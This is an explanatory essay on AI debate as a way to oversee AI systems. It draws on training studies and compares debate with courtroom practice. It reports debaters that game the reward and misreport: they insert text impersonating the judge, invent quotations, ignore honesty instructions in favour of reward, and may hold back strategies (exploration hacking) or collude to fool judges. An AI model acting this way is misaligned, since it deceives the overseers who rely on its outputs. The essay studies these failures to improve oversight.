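In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters to debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. At each turn the model wrote two versions of a speech and continued the debate from each. It learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The trained model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate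 when two copies of the trained model debated than when two copies of the starting version did. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no similar improvement in accuracy.

Replies did little to improve the judge's accuracy. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time when the debaters never saw each other's arguments. The judge was as accurate with one speech per side as with two. With training, debaters learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the story. A weak debater's biggest failing may therefore be a poorly supported opening case rather than a missing reply, at least for models of this size.

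The DeepMind researchers trained a stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition mathematics. Alice solved a problem, Bob criticised her solution, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite decided whether her final answer was correct. They compared this with two ways of training Alice alone:

| Source of Alice's reward | Alice's highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| A judge who sees only her solution | 72.6% |
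| A judge who also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with the answer key. More usefully, Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak when she trained with Bob as her opponent. Without Bob, her accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising, a pattern known as reward hacking. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them.

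Although Alice and Bob had identical weights, the contest was uneven. In early trials Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit his criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, although he could reason in private for as long as he liked. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they attribute his advantage to moving second, which lets him adapt his criticism to Alice's solution, while she has to prepare for any criticism he might make.

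In early trials, Alice kept improving but her critic did not learn, which is the closest this work comes to testing unequal debaters. These trials went no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse. The researchers conclude that the critic, Bob, must train alongside Alice. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who found that having a critic made answers more accurate, while selecting the critic's most persuasive drafts added little. That test used only ten programming questions, so it is weak evidence against the need for an equally trained critic.

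The researchers also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then began to invent quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice reply nearly restored the accuracy she had reached with the stronger judge. A reply had made no difference with that judge, which was better able to check claims alone.

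A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which the DeepMind researchers discuss, had a more worrying result. Alice's solutions became more accurate, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones because Bob learned to condemn almost everything in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates, he would first agree with Alice and then attack her in the final statement, when she could no longer answer. Alice still did best by giving a good solution, even if the judge would probably reject it. A designer who wants only better solutions might accept this, but it would be a serious failure for anyone relying on the verdicts.

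### How to pay the debaters

If each debater's reward is the judge's confidence in its answer, the two rewards always add up to one, so one debater can gain only at the other's expense. If the reward is instead the logarithm of that confidence, the two rewards add up to −2.4 when the judge is 90% sure and −1.4 when the judge is undecided, so debaters who cooperated could raise their total reward by keeping the judge in doubt. Arnesen and colleagues found that training with the logarithm produced a slightly weaker debater, which won 41% of its debates against one trained on the judge's confidence itself. The DeepMind researchers also tried allowing draws, which did not help.

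Rewards can override instructions, so telling debaters to be honest is a poor substitute for a reward that favors honesty. The DeepMind researchers told Bob to confirm Alice's solution if it was correct, but rewarded him only when the judge rejected it. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. In another test, they told Alice to give wrong answers, but she learned to give right ones because those won more often.

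Designers could fine debaters for exposed lies, as Boudreau and McCubbins did with human experts. Suppose an invented criticism raises Bob's chance of winning from 30% to 60%, and Alice can expose it one time in five. The fine must then be more than 1.5 times the value of winning to make the lie unprofitable. If the lie were a false quotation that a program could always catch by checking Alice's text, a fine of just over 0.3 times that value would be enough. Small fines can therefore deter lies that a program can reliably detect, but lies that take judgement to detect need large fines, which would also hurt honest critics whenever the judge made a mistake.

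Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring directly how much a procedure pays for the truth. Accuracy can mislead, they argue, because a judge who believed whatever a model chose to say would often be right as long as models are mostly truthful, yet would provide no supervision at all. Their agent score difference is

log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>

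where *p*<sub>T</sub> is the judge's confidence in the true answer when the model argues for it, and *p*<sub>F</sub> is the judge's confidence in the false answer when the model argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29. A difference of zero would mean that lying pays as well as telling the truth.

In a simultaneous debate between identical copies, *p*<sub>F</sub> is 1 − *p*<sub>T</sub>, so the agent score difference is the logarithm of the truth advantage. With unequal debaters, each has its own. If the truth advantage is 3, decisiveness is 1 and the judge's confidence equals the chance of winning, the contest formula gives:

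| Debater's resources, as a multiple of its opponent's | Reward when right | Reward when wrong | Gain from being right | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A debater with a hundred times its opponent's resources wins almost regardless of which answer it defends, so it gains almost nothing by choosing the true one. Inequality therefore affects training as well as verdicts, because the stronger debater stops learning to prefer the truth. This may partly explain why training against a fixed critic failed.

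Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, using a version based on squared errors with a maximum of 2. Debate scored about 1.4 and consultancy about 0.3. A judge who ignored the models scored 1.2. This is because a model that wants the judge's agreement already gains by giving the answer the judge would have chosen, which is usually correct on easy problems. Debate therefore added little to the incentive the judge's own knowledge provided.

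### Whether training finds the best arguments

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Here the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. One of the safety case's main claims is that training has come close to a global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with any other strategy.

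Two copies of a model with the same weights could learn the same skills, but training may not make them equally good at debating in their separate roles. If one copy, Bob, never tries the criticism that would defeat a certain kind of false argument, he earns no reward for it and so doesn't learn to use it. The other copy, Alice, then wins with that argument as if Bob had fewer resources. A model might also deliberately avoid some strategies so that training does not reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking.

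The safety case therefore needs evidence that the debaters are not missing strategies that would earn them much more reward. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably. One of their suggestions is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward then falls sharply, her earlier success depended on Bob being undertrained. A stable reward would be reassuring but not conclusive, since Bob might still miss the same criticisms after the extra training.

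The safety case allows for a critic that needs more compute than the other debater by a polynomial factor. As in prover-estimator debate, that factor can still be very large.

The two copies must also both try to win. The DeepMind researchers warn that models that are already somewhat misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to prevent this by starting debate training before a model has any tendency to collude.

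### Budgets, stakes and settlements

Litigants choose how much to spend, but AI debaters do not pay for their compute, and the designer can fix how much they get in advance. Economic results about how litigants choose their spending, including those on loser-pays rules, therefore mostly do not apply to debate training, though results about what happens at a given resource ratio still apply.

The designer can also see what resources the debaters used, and can tell the judge how many drafts each one wrote. A judge needs this kind of information to correct for selective evidence, but courts usually lack it. DeepMind's debaters kept their private reasoning from the judge and each other, much as lawyers keep their trial preparation confidential, but the designer could have chosen to reveal it.

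The designer of an AI debate can correct a verdict by making the debaters swap sides and start again, as often as the designer likes, with no memory of the previous run. A court can order a retrial, but it cannot make the two lawyers exchange clients and start afresh, because the witnesses would remember the first trial and each lawyer would know the other side's secrets.

Opposing litigants may have very different stakes, for example when only one of them cares about the precedent. AI debaters whose rewards add up to one have equal stakes in each debate. But both are what Galanter calls repeat players, because training reinforces a trick that wins one debate, and both copies of the model may then use it in thousands of later debates.

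Most lawsuits settle, so the cases that reach a verdict are an unrepresentative sample. In training, the designer can require a debate on every question. Accuracy on a random sample of questions is then a good estimate of accuracy on the whole set, though not on harder or vaguer questions outside it. If debaters choose their own answers, they can still choose the same one, which is similar to settling and leaves the judge with little to decide.

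Courts punish witnesses who lie under oath, and lawyers may not knowingly present false evidence. An AI debater who lies usually loses only if the judge notices. The DeepMind researchers compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that he may lie because they plan to keep only Alice's first answer after training. But a lawyer is more constrained than Bob, since one who invented quotations from the other side's documents would risk professional discipline.

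### Errors that both copies share

Opposing lawyers usually have different training, sources and experience, so one may notice what the other misses. But two debaters that are copies of the same model have the same gaps in their knowledge. If one makes a mistake because the model has learned a false formula, the other will probably accept it.

Suppose an independent critic would find 80% of Alice's errors. If half of her errors are careless slips and the other half come from false beliefs shared by Bob, a copy of Alice, then Bob might find 80% of the slips and none of the other errors, or 40% overall. More compute might help Bob find more slips, but giving him as much as Alice has does not correct the false beliefs they share.

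In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate reliably helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's opinion rather than summarising it. A debater who knows the answer may still struggle to persuade the judge. When the DeepMind researchers trained Bob with the answer key, he learned to recognise correct solutions fairly well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

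In self-play, a model debates a copy of itself, so the debaters have equal ability but share blind spots. A designer could use two different models to reduce shared mistakes, but this would require more memory and could make the debaters unequal in skill.

### Rules of evidence for AI debates

Advocates have long tried to exploit juries' weaknesses, and much of American evidence law exists to limit the damage. Relevant evidence is normally admissible, but Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a court exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. The designer of an AI debate could similarly train debaters not to use certain kinds of argument, or have a mediator remove those arguments before the judge reads the debate. The word limit on Bob's criticisms already works like a crude rule of this kind.

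Removing misleading arguments may be safer than warning judges about them, because people may notice a bias and still follow it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater used arguments designed to exploit a cognitive bias, and about 62% of human judges sided with that debater. The 13 judges whose comments alluded to a bias sided with that debater just as often as those who noticed nothing wrong. Judges who looked for logical inconsistencies seemed more resistant, but there were only eight of them.

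A mediator who removes misleading arguments must first recognise them, and a strong debater could learn to exploit the mediator too. Some legal rules would not be worth copying. For example, lawyer-client privilege protects the relationship between lawyers and clients by keeping their conversations out of court, but this makes the truth somewhat harder to find.

AI researchers can test a proposed rule by running the same debates with and without it, on questions whose answers they know, and comparing the judge's accuracy. Courts can seldom do this. Researchers can also give one debater more compute and check whether the rule still helps. For example, a word limit might protect the judge from long arguments by the debater with more compute, but it might also stop the other debater from explaining a subtle error.
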